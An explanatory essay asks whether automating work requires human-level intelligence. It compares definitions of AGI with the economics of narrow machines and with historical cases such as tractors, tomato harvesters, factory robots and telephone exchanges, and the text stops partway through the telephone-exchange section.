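# Does automating a task require human-level intelligence?

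## Tasks, jobs and what "as smart as a human" means

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. For most of its history, the machines were devices such as looms, pumps and adding machines, which nobody thought were intelligent. Since the 1950s, the field of artificial intelligence (AI) has aimed to build a machine as intelligent as a person, and people now tend to conflate this aim with automation. They reason that a machine able to do someone's work must be about as smart as that person, or that a job is safe as long as no machine is that smart. Both inferences assume that automating work requires human-level intelligence. Whether it does depends on how much work is being automated and on what "intelligence" means.

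A restaurant dishwashing machine is mindless, but it cleans plates faster than a person at a sink. It does nothing else, so it can't scrape the plates, carry them to the shelf, or tell whether what it is washing is a dish. Yet washing dishes is a paid job, and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, included "Dishwasher" on a lecture slide listing human jobs and asked whether machines could do them. The economists Autor and Thompson (2026) observe in *Beyond Job Displacement* that most tools, from chainsaws to pocket calculators, outperform people at their one task.

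The dishwashing machine is a narrow machine, meaning a machine or program built for one task or a small family of tasks and of little use for others. Narrow machines can be very sophisticated. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, but Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, pointed out that moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would take significant reprogramming. They compared this to operating on a person's brain before each new sort of task. Watson lacked general intelligence, which is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without anyone rebuilding the system for each.

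### Tasks, jobs and workers

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable output, such as a welded seam, a routed call or a clean plate. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do, including those not in the job description. Automating a task means having a machine produce its output without a person doing the work. Replacing a worker means needing fewer people for the same output, even if no machine does the whole job.

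Machines can do some of the tasks in a job without doing the whole job, as happened with supermarket cashiers. A cashier finds the price of each item, adds up the bill and takes the money, but also checks the age of anyone buying wine, spots leaking bottles and deals with impatient customers. Barcode scanners and electronic tills automated the pricing and the adding. Shops still needed cashiers, but each one could serve more customers an hour, so a shop could manage with fewer of them unless its sales grew enough to keep them all busy.

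With self-checkout, a shop also needs fewer cashiers, even though none of its machines can lift a tin out of a basket. Customers do the scanning themselves, unpaid, while one attendant watches a row of machines.

Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two groups whose routine tasks computers took over in the past four decades. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic, leaving difficult reconciliations that fewer people could do. Scanners and stock systems took over the inventory clerks' more skilled work, tracking stock and calculating prices, leaving counting and shelving that more people could do. Employment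 totals don't strictly measure replacement, since output also changed over those decades, but they are enough to show that we can't predict what will happen to a job just from knowing that machines do some of its tasks.

Full automation means that machines can do all paid work, including work that does not yet exist, better or more cheaply than people. Including future work matters because new occupations emerge. American statistical agencies did not recognise "web designer" as an occupation before 1990 or "data scientist" before 2018, so machines that could do every job of 1985 would still leave people with plenty of work today.

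### Likeness to human cognition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level, but researchers disagree about how to tell whether a machine has it. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, defined AGI as rivaling the human brain in complexity and speed and being usable in essentially any operation that otherwise needs a human intelligence (quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). His definition requires a machine both to resemble a person and to get work done. Most later definitions use only one of these criteria or replace both with learning.

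Current versions of the resemblance criterion borrow from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and tests AI systems with the kinds of test batteries psychologists give people. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They propose giving the same unseen tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then recording what share of the people the machine outperforms on each faculty. Both approaches compare the machine's profile of abilities with that of humans, regardless of how the machine produces its answers.

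A gap in such a profile is a limited guide to which jobs a machine can do. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at *some* real-world tasks that most people can do. It may still do others well. A machine with no social cognition, for example, may be a good welder. They also warn that cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the actual workflow. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, argues that a new technology often transforms a process instead of repeating what people did, so measuring a machine's human-level abilities may be beside the point when predicting its usefulness. Self-checkout, for example, changed the process by having customers scan their own goods.

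### Efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued against measuring intelligence by performance. He separated skill, which is how well a system does a given task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. A comparison of intelligence must also account for the range of tasks and how far they differ from anything the system has met before. Two equally strong players can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one has practised for a year and the other for 45,000 years, which is how much play OpenAI used to train its program for the video game *Dota 2*. The program beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to defeat it.

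Chollet argues that engineers can give a system skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good move. When a new situation arises, the system finds the nearest stored one and plays its move. With enough entries, the table will master any task for which someone can generate unlimited examples. Adding entries increases its skill at the game but not its ability to handle anything outside it.

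We infer intelligence from skill because we are used to judging people, and for people the inference is sound. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability that could also have been used to learn other things. A chess program can play equally well without that ability. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn many new tasks. He built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test this kind of learning.

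Chollet holds that the distinction can be ignored, and a machine judged by its performance on a task, if and only if nobody wants it to do more than the task as first specified. A dishwasher meets that condition, but a household robot doesn't, because it will have to work in kitchens its makers never planned for. Designing the dishwasher still took intelligence, since somebody had to work out how to clean plates with jets of hot water. Chollet argues that when an engineer writes out the solution to a problem as a program, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry a proof. By his definition, then, automating a task takes intelligence, but all of it can come from the engineers.

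### Work done

In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test" that AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his suggestion that progress could then be measured as the fraction of jobs that machines can do. His 2008 slide drew on a job bank with more than 1,500 entries and included a geographer, a roofer's helper and a marriage counsellor as well as the dishwasher.

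Nilsson amended the test in the same article. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he decided that machines need only be *capable* of doing the jobs, partly because many jobs, such as making buggy whips, disappear for reasons other than automation. MIRI favoured the test as a working definition but admitted that it is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations.

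In a summary that Adams and colleagues reproduce, Nilsson wrote that a machine with real human-level intelligence would make it possible to automate most paid tasks. The employment test relies on the converse, that automating those jobs would show human-level intelligence. This follows only if nothing short of human-level intelligence could do them. Nilsson knew that people could instead build a special-purpose system for each kind of work, but he argued against this and for building educable systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs.

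The best-known definition of this family is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" leaves room for work that humans still do better, and the plural "systems" seems to allow a large fleet of narrow machines, each good at one thing. The threshold still has to be high for the term to be useful. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that if "human-level" only meant making something that buyers prefer to the human product, many existing machines would qualify. It also thinks that replacing people in every useful skill is too high a bar, because machines would never meet it if a few diners insisted on human waiters.

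### Performance and generality

Much of the confusion comes from treating performance and generality as one quantity. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) separate them in *Position: Levels of AGI*. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Their grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems. They filled it in as of September 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones it covers.

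| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
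| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

In Morris and colleagues' table, the narrow column had entries in every row, including a protein-structure predictor and a chess engine that outperform every human, while the general column had entries only in its first row. They placed calculator software below all of these, at level 0, "No AI". Systems had thus achieved high performance at one task with very little or no generality.

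Two columns are a crude way to record breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scheme treats generality as a yes-or-no property. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades it in levels, and Chollet too regards general intelligence as a matter of degree. The scheme is also a limited guide to employment, because Morris and colleagues define AGI by non-physical tasks and treat bodily skill as an optional extra. A machine could therefore reach a high level of AGI in their sense without replacing any plumbers.

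"Human-level" and "general" are also different standards. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) reserves "AGI" for a system that can learn anything any agent can learn, and argues that people fall well short of this. He borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which the million fibres of an infant's optic nerve are scrambled in a fixed random order and the child never learns to see as well as others do. Narrow programs can estimate a person's age and sex from a photograph of the retina, which Yampolskiy counts among the things no human could learn. He would call an AGI restricted to what humans can do "human-level AI", which is what most writers mean by "AGI". His examples suggest that abilities can't all be ranked on a single scale with humans at one point.

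### One task, one job, all work

The choice among these definitions can settle the question without any evidence about actual machines. Suppose a hundred thousand separate narrow machines together did all paid work. They would be human-level AI by Nilsson's test and AGI by the charter's wording, at least if "outperform" covers doing the same work for less money. Anyone who defines intelligence by work done can therefore say that full automation requires human-level intelligence, but the claim is true by definition and doesn't show what the machines are like inside. By Chollet's definition, or on a battery of cognitive tests, the same machines might rate very low, and whether such a collection could ever do all paid work is a question of fact. Automating a single task, such as washing a plate, does not meet the work-based standard, nor does it imply efficient learning or a human-like profile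 of abilities.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) did a similar exercise with real systems. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked rival families of definition against the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a performance-based definition but not under those based on human test batteries or skill acquisition. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were substituting for labour. He did all the scoring himself, so the exact verdicts carry limited weight, but their disagreement does not depend on fine judgements, because the definitions measure different things.

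Three claims therefore need separate treatment, with intelligence understood as general intelligence so that none of them is true or false by definition.

1. One task: a machine can produce the output of a given task without having general intelligence.
2. One job: machines without general intelligence can do everything in some worker's job, the unlisted tasks included, so that no person is left doing any of it. Replacing some of the workers who hold a job takes less than this, as the cashiers found.
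3. All work: machines without general intelligence can bring about full automation.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it. Even plentiful evidence for the one-task claim does not establish the all-work claim, because a machine for every task on today's list would not cover the tasks that nobody has listed yet.

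## The argument that replacing a worker takes no human-like mind

The usual case for the one-task claim starts from what an employer is buying. It has three premises:

1. An employer pays for the output of tasks, not for the mind behind it.
2. A process unlike human thought can produce many of those outputs.
3. If that process is cheaper, the employer can do without the worker.

It follows that a machine can replace a worker without being as smart as a person, or smart at all.

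In *Automated intelligence is not AI*, Katja Grace (2020) questioned the habit of thinking of "artificial intelligence" as whatever technology ends up automating human mental work. She found that what replaced mental work in the past often didn't resemble thinking. Her examples come from the kitchen and mainly support premise 2.

The think tank RethinkX makes the whole argument about the labour market on a short web page, *Myth* (2026). It rejects the idea that the disruption of labour has to wait for AGI. It argues that folding laundry, stocking shelves and picking fruit take competence at those tasks, and it expects a collection of narrow systems with robot bodies to do them.

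### Three ways to do without thought

The intelligence behind an automated task can all come from the engineers, as Chollet points out. Someone carving a rabbit out of chocolate has to know what a rabbit looks like and how to move the knife to make that shape. With a rabbit-shaped mould, only the mould's maker needs to know what a rabbit looks like, and only once. Melting and pouring the chocolate may still take some intelligence, as Grace concedes, but it takes no knowledge of rabbits. Similarly, people may once have made toast by holding bread near a fire, watching its colour and adjusting. A toaster holds the slice at a fixed distance from a steady heat source for a fixed time, and its designers worked out these settings beforehand.

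Designers who do the thinking in advance don't have to copy the worker's steps. In Jönköping, Sweden, cottagers used to make matches by hand, dividing up the work of cutting the wood, gluing the boxes and coating the tips. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) describes how a factory there hired the inventor Alexander Lagerman in 1870 to mechanise the process further. His machines combined many of the separate tasks, often in a way that looked nothing like the manual sequence.

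Thought is also unnecessary where nothing needs judging. A person pouring orange juice has to recognise the glass and the juice, work out where each is, and watch both. Grace's juice dispenser has a button that a glass can press only from a narrow range of positions, and the juice falls inside the glass in all of them, so the dispenser doesn't need to locate the glass.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, described this approach in general terms in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Langlois, who returned to the essay four decades later, quotes Simon's two ways to make a mechanism work in a complex and changing environment: build in the ability to adapt, or simplify and stabilise the environment. Langlois's example is crossing North America. Early explorers walked and climbed, relying on the human body's ability to adapt to rough ground. A locomotive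 can't do that, so the railway companies laid tracks.

According to Langlois, machines handle variation in their surroundings well when it falls within a known set of possibilities, but not otherwise. A machine can sort square, round and triangular pegs if its designers expected those three shapes, but it will fail if anything else arrives. Firms therefore put people between the machine and the outside world to turn messy input into something routine. A professor does this when reducing an essay to a letter grade that the registrar's office can process.

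The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "enveloping" for fitting the surroundings to the machine. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* gives the example of the dishwasher, which works because it is a closed box. It gets plates as clean as hand washing does, but by a drastically different process. Floridi also applies the idea to AI. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes, he describes AI as separating success at a task "from any need to be intelligent in doing so".

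A cheap resource can also replace thought. Someone cleaning an oven looks at the dirt, identifies the different materials and plans how to remove them. A self-cleaning oven just gets very hot, so it doesn't need to distinguish grease from sugar. Grace points out that we could make toast the same way, by leaving many slices at different distances from the fire and eating whichever came out right. That would save attention but waste bread, which made little sense when people had lots of intelligence and not much bread. She argues that if we automate a task before we have computers that act much like brains, we will tend to replace the thought with something cheap at the time, such as metal.

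### The break-even sum

All of these methods cost money before they save any, because somebody has to make the mould, lay the track or build an oven that can stand the heat. The setup cost is the one-time expense of getting a machine ready to do a given task, including design, tooling, data and changes to the workplace.

Suppose a machine costs $200,000 to set up and then $0.20 for each piece it makes, while a worker costs $1.20 a piece. Every machine-made piece saves $1.00, so the machine pays for itself after 200,000 pieces. In general, if F is the setup cost, m the machine's cost per piece and h the human cost per piece, the break-even number is

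n = F / (h − m)

and if m is as high as h, no number of pieces is enough.

| Pieces made | Total cost with workers | Total cost with the machine | Machine cost per piece, setup included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $12,000 | $202,000 | $20.20 |
| 200,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $1.20 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $400,000 | $0.40 |

The formula doesn't include the machine's intelligence, but how often the task repeats matters a great deal. If the machine wears out after five years, the employer needs to make at least 40,000 pieces a year to break even, and more if it borrowed the setup money. If the factory makes ten versions of the piece and each needs its own $200,000 setup, it has to make 200,000 of each. A worker who can switch versions after a few minutes' explanation adds almost no setup cost.

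Grace makes the same comparison without numbers. People always have flexible intelligence available because it is useful for so many things, but they rarely own an inflexible tool that exactly fits a new problem. If the problem keeps coming up, the tool can become worth paying for.

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) call the break-even point the "minimum viable scale" and estimate it for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredient quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did all of it would save about $14,000 a year. Developing, installing and maintaining the system would cost far more than that, so the bakers keep the task even if a machine could do it well.

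Several of the same researchers have since refined the estimate in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). They identified 420 visual tasks across 263 American occupations and calculated what share of the pay for them would be worth automating. The share is 10.8% if every firm has to build its own systems, and 99.6% if a single system for each task serves the whole economy. The underlying technology is the same in both cases, but the number of users sharing the setup cost differs, which also affects how accurate a system is worth paying for. Both figures come from a cost model rather than a count of what firms have done, and Li and colleagues treat economy-wide sharing as an upper bound.

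Narrow machines therefore tend to take over work that repeats often, while people keep work that is rare or varied. Langlois illustrates this with pin-making. In Adam Smith's day, ten men could make about 48,000 pins a day. By 1980, one person minding 24 machines could make about 6 million. But nobody would build those machines to make a dozen pins of an unusual shape. Simon thought people would keep their advantage in general-purpose problem solving, in flexible use of their senses and hands, and in being able to walk to wherever these abilities were needed. Langlois argues that this division of labour doesn't depend on AI remaining limited, because it will still make economic sense to build machines that do one narrow thing very well for high-volume work.

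The cost comparison should favour people over robots in small factories, and a few years ago it apparently did. According to *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*, MIT researchers visited 34 American manufacturers with 500 employees or fewer and found only one that had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years. A Japanese multinational had taken over that firm and paid for the automation. Ben Armstrong of MIT said in 2022 that slightly less than 10% of American manufacturers had industrial robots, as MIT Sloan reported. He blamed high integration costs, which are part of setup cost, but also workforce problems and the robots' limits.

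### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is roughly right, though some customers care who serves them. The automat, a restaurant where diners took their food from coin-operated compartments, failed to displace waiters in the 1950s. Adam Dorr, in *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics*, written for RethinkX, accepts that people may keep a few roles, such as politician, diplomat and coach, but argues that the world won't need 4 billion of them. This seems fair, since most paid work is not like these roles. Employers also pay for work that nobody has listed, so "the output" is harder to specify than it sounds in the premise.

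It can also be hard to know whether the output is any good. A glance is enough to check a chocolate rabbit, but a medical diagnosis or a bridge design would be expensive to check, so employers use qualified people partly to have a reason to trust the answer. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), automation is worthwhile only if the output is cheap to produce and a person can verify it affordably. Suppose that checking each machine-made piece in the sum above cost $0.90, and that the worker's pieces needed no check. The saving would fall to $0.10 a piece, and the machine would need 2 million pieces to pay for itself instead of 200,000. In the model, the cost of verification rises steeply for tasks whose results take a long time to appear.

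Premise 2 is defensible as long as "many" doesn't mean "most". Grace's examples prove that thoughtless processes can replace thoughtful ones. But she chose them from tasks that were already automated, so we can't infer from them how much of the remaining work is similar. RethinkX's examples, which include AlphaFold and chess and Go engines, have the same problem, but they show that the premise applies to more than simple household chores.

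RethinkX makes premise 2 look easier to defend than it is by treating AGI as a conscious or "sapient" mind. Few people would insist that a robot has to be conscious to stock a shelf. The more serious doubt is whether a machine without general intelligence can cope when the shelf has collapsed. For the early years, RethinkX's answer is teleoperation, in which a person takes control of the robot remotely whenever its software can't manage. Teleoperation may well be profitable, especially if one operator can look after several robots, but it isn't evidence that the work can be done without a human mind, because the operator does the difficult part while in control.

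Premise 3 concerns what an employer *can* do, and a cheaper machine doesn't always mean fewer workers. Li and colleagues find that each improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the one before, so the cheapest arrangement is often for a machine to do most of a task and a person to do the rest. When each firm builds its own systems, this partial automation accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points. The firm then needs fewer hours of human work for the same output, but it still needs some. Armstrong went further, saying that firms investing in robots or advanced software end up hiring more people. That is consistent with Premise 3, because growing sales can outweigh the labour saved, as with the cashiers. Firms that buy robots may also be the ones that were already doing well.

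Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, examined which tasks its business customers automate when they pay by the amount of text processed. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated usage, and more expensive tasks were generally more popular. Anthropic infers that running cost matters little here, and that businesses probably automate where the model is capable and the result is worth more than the fee. This challenges premise 3 less than it seems to, because a task that costs more to run on Claude would often also cost more to give to a person, and the break-even point depends on the difference between the two costs.

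### From some workers to all workers

The argument shows that machines without human-like minds can replace some workers. It would extend to all workers only if "many" in premise 2 became "all" and the machine were cheaper for every task, including rare ones. Narrow machines need a separate setup for each rare task. If people will only ever do a task 5,000 times, and a machine would save $1 each time, automating it is worthwhile only if the setup costs less than $5,000.

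Setup costs may fall, because firms can share systems and a broadly trained model may need only some customising for each use. This customising is the "last mile" in the title of Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. But sharing only helps with tasks that the technology can do. Even when one system per task serves the whole American economy, the visual work that Li and colleagues find worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all pay.

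Dorr predicts that by 2045 there will be virtually nothing a person can do that a machine can't do better for a tiny fraction of the cost, even if individual robots don't have "fully sapient" AGI. He calculates that a robot with a lifetime cost of $10,000, working 22 hours a day for five years, would cost 25 cents an hour. The arithmetic is correct, since five years of such days come to about 40,000 hours, but a low hourly cost doesn't show that the robot can do the work. If each new job requires new engineering, Dorr's calculation leaves out that setup cost. If instead the same robot can go from digging ditches to sewing clothes to mopping floors without anyone re-engineering it, it has a good deal of general intelligence, conscious or not. In that case, Dorr may be right about the jobs, but he won't have shown that narrow machines can do them.

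He also compares workers to horses, which in most regions lost their work within 15 years of the car's arrival. The comparison illustrates the one-task claim well, because a car has nothing like a horse's mind. But people kept working horses mainly to pull and carry things, and once machines did that more cheaply, there was little else for a horse to do. A person who loses one kind of work can move to another, including kinds that don't exist yet. Dorr answers that AI and robots will take the new jobs too. That is a forecast about how capable machines will become. It doesn't follow from the three premises, so it needs its own evidence.

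## Tractors, factory robots and telephone exchanges as cases

Tractors, factory robots and automatic telephone exchanges all took over work from large numbers of people, and for most of their history they had nothing close to general intelligence. All three therefore support the one-task claim, but some are stronger evidence than others because the tasks required different amounts of thinking when people did them.

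### Tractors

On American farms, tractors first replaced horses and mules. The number of these animals on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). By 1960 fewer than 3 million remained, and farms had more than 4.5 million tractors. Tractors supplied about 11% of the pulling power on farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

Horses need food and care whether or not they are working. Growing feed for US horses and mules took about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that, compared with the years around 1920, tractors in 1944 saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of looking after animals. Nearly half of the labour saved therefore came from having fewer animals to look after, regardless of how well tractors ploughed.

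Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving at least 3.44 billion hours of labor a year, equal to the work of about 1.7 million people, or 24% of farm employment at the time. No official estimate covered the years after 1944, so they calculated how many extra hours the 1959 crop would have taken at 1944 rates. They then credited the tractor with three-quarters of the hours saved before the harvest and none of those saved during it. This is deliberately cautious, since tractors also pulled and powered many of the new harvesting machines. Tractors appealed to farmers partly because the work could be done on time without relying on hired help, which was often hard to find.

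The first petrol tractors could do fewer jobs than a horse. They were huge, and they could plough but couldn't weed between the rows of a growing crop. The Farmall of 1924 was the first that could, and rubber tyres, which arrived in the 1930s, made tractors better at hauling. Farmers kept both horses and tractors until a tractor could do everything a horse did. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules.

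Farmers also changed their farms to suit the machine. In a 1916 Illinois survey, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. The extra land spread the tractor's price over more work.

The driver still decided whether the soil was dry enough, looked out for rocks and steered, so the tractor didn't need to think. The driver also had to pay more attention to ditches than before, because a horse will usually avoid them on its own. The tractor mostly replaced muscle power, so we can learn little from its success about whether machines can replace human thinking.

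The tractor does show that supplying judgement doesn't protect a worker's job. A farmhand behind a team of horses provided both judgement and labour. Once one driver could plough much more land in a day, the farm needed fewer people for either. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), 80% to 90% of American workers were in agriculture in the 18th century. Fewer than 2% are today, and people still did the thinking on farms during nearly all of that decline.

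Machines have begun to take over the driver's part as well, though the great majority of tractors still have a driver. Satellite guidance has steered tractors along straight rows for years, usually with a driver in the cab. In 2022 John Deere announced a tractor that could till a field with the cab empty, and in January 2025 it presented a second version of the system, with 16 cameras. A farmer takes the tractor to the field, starts it from a phone and can then leave. Tillage is an easy task to start with because there is no crop to damage and the system mainly has to detect obstacles.

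### A tomato for the machine

Picking tomatoes takes more judgement than ploughing. The picker has to see which fruits are ripe and remove them without crushing them or harming the plant. Because tomatoes on the same plant ripen at different times, pickers in California used to go through each field several times. A machine that worked the same way would have had to detect ripe fruit and grip it gently, and in the 1950s nobody could build one.

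Two researchers at the University of California, Davis, changed the tomato plant so that a machine could harvest it without having to distinguish ripe fruit on the vine from unripe fruit. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder, developed a firm tomato that could stand rough handling and ripened almost all at once. Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, led the design of a harvester that cut off the whole plant, lifted it and shook the fruit loose. This destroyed the plant, so the machine could harvest each field only once, which was enough with Hanna's variety.

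Growers had little reason to buy the tomato harvester while they could hire Mexican labourers cheaply under the bracero guest-worker programme. The programme ended in 1964. By 1968 machines were harvesting about 95% of California's processing tomatoes, which are used for canning and sauces.

People still did some of the judging, but after the fruit was picked. A dozen or so rode on each harvester and removed green fruit, rotten fruit and lumps of earth as the crop went past on a belt. Electronic sorters took over much of that work in the 1970s. Tomatoes tough enough for the harvester were good enough for canning, but not many people want them in a salad, and American growers still pick most fresh-market tomatoes by hand.

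### How an early robot worked

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that moves in three or more axes and can serve several purposes. Lifts and conveyor belts don't qualify, because each does only one thing. In the early robots, "reprogrammable" meant only that a person could replace one list of movements with another, which was not a step towards general intelligence.

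The first robot in regular factory use was the Unimate, a hydraulic arm that General Motors installed at a plant in New Jersey in 1961 to lift hot metal castings out of a machine. It learned a task roughly as follows:

1. A person used hand controls to move the arm to the first position and pressed a button to record it.
2. Sensors measured how far each joint had turned or extended, and the robot stored those numbers on a magnetic drum.
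3. The person repeated this for every later position, adding instructions to open or close the gripper or to wait for a signal from another machine.
4. To do the task, the robot read the first set of numbers and moved each joint until its sensor reading matched. Then it went on to the next set, and after the last it started again.

The recording contained the arm's positions but no information about the casting. If the casting was missing, the gripper still closed and the arm moved to the next station empty. A welding robot of this kind would weld in exactly the same place every time, so the weld would be useless if the car door had slipped by a centimetre.

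Factories therefore had to make the workspace match the recording. They bought or built fixtures, which are clamps that hold each part in the same position. They also needed nearly identical parts, since a slightly bent panel would put the weld in the wrong place even in a perfect fixture. They put the robot in a cage because it couldn't detect a person in its path. This was Simon's second method, stabilising the environment, and it was expensive. Even now, about two-thirds of what a firm spends on a robot goes to specialist companies that install, program and maintain the equipment, according to earlier research cited in *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020).

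Welding and painting by hand take more skill than pulling a plough. A human welder watches the seam and adjusts to it, whereas early robots could weld without this skill because the work was arranged so that they didn't need to adjust. These robots are somewhat better evidence than the tractor that a machine can do a job without a worker's judgement, though much of what they replaced was still strength, steadiness and endurance.

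Factory robots can fail when nobody has made their work regular enough, as Tesla found with its Model 3. The company planned to build the car on an unusually automated line and to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but it made fewer than 2,500 in total in the last three months of that year. One robot was supposed to place fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. The mats were soft and never lay the same way twice, so the robot kept failing to pick them up, which held up battery production.

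Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in April 2018 that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that humans were underrated. The company removed a complicated network of conveyors, gave some of the work back to people and opened another assembly line in a large tent. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June. Engineers also tested cars with and without the mats, found no noticeable difference in the noise inside, and stopped fitting them.

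This was one company in a great hurry, so the episode isn't good evidence that robots could never have done the work. It does show that a task can be trivial for a person and still be too hard for a machine that relies on fixed positions. Tesla solved the mat problem by having someone ask a question outside the robot's task, whether the car needed mats at all, rather than by using a cleverer robot or a person to handle them.

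### What robots did to employment

Industrial robots became common enough in the 1990s and 2000s for economists to look for their effects on whole regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) between 1990 and 2007. During most of that period the country added about one robot for every thousand workers.

They had no count of the robots in each zone, only national figures for each industry, so they estimated how exposed each zone was from the industries it started with:

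exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per thousand workers in that industry)

For example, if 30% of a town's workers make cars, and the car industry adds 100 robots per thousand workers while other industries add none, the town's exposure is 30 robots per thousand workers.

American firms might also buy robots because of something else that affects jobs, such as a slump in their industry. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo based their measure on robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States. They also found that the more exposed zones hadn't already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990.

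Robots lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and average wages by 0.77% in a zone with average exposure, compared with a zone with none. That comes to about six fewer jobs for each robot. This figure includes jobs lost in shops and on building sites when factory workers had less to spend, so it doesn't mean that one robot did the work of six people. The national estimate is lower, at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. It is also less certain, because it depends on a model of how the zones trade with each other.

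Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014 and found different results. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs, but also with about two more jobs outside manufacturing, mostly in firms that provide services to other businesses. Total employment hardly changed. Both figures are imprecise, and neither is clearly different from zero under the more cautious of the paper's two methods for calculating the margin of error.

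Social security records also show what happened to individual workers. People who already worked in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant when robots arrived, because employers moved them to other tasks, often better-paid ones. Those who had to leave their plant lost earnings. Most of the lost manufacturing jobs would otherwise have gone to young people starting work. In the regions most exposed to robots, more young people went to university instead of into vocational training.

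Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing job losses were concentrated in places with weaker unions, and they suspect that the cost of firing people in Germany encouraged firms to retrain them. If so, much of the difference between the two countries came from employers and institutions, since both used the same general kind of robot. Knowing how intelligent a machine is isn't enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs to it.

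Both studies end before anyone used broadly trained models to run robots, so they are evidence about machines that followed programs written for particular tasks. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million factory robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. It attributes the expected growth to improving AI and easier programming, though as a trade association it has an interest in an optimistic forecast.

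### Telephone exchanges

The telephone exchange is the best of the three cases, because the work automated there was largely mental. In the early 20th century, every telephone line in a neighbourhood ran to a switchboard at the local exchange. A caller told the operator which number they wanted. She found the right socket among thousands, plugged in a wire to join the two lines, and pulled it out when the call ended. If the other line belonged to a different exchange, she worked with an operator there.

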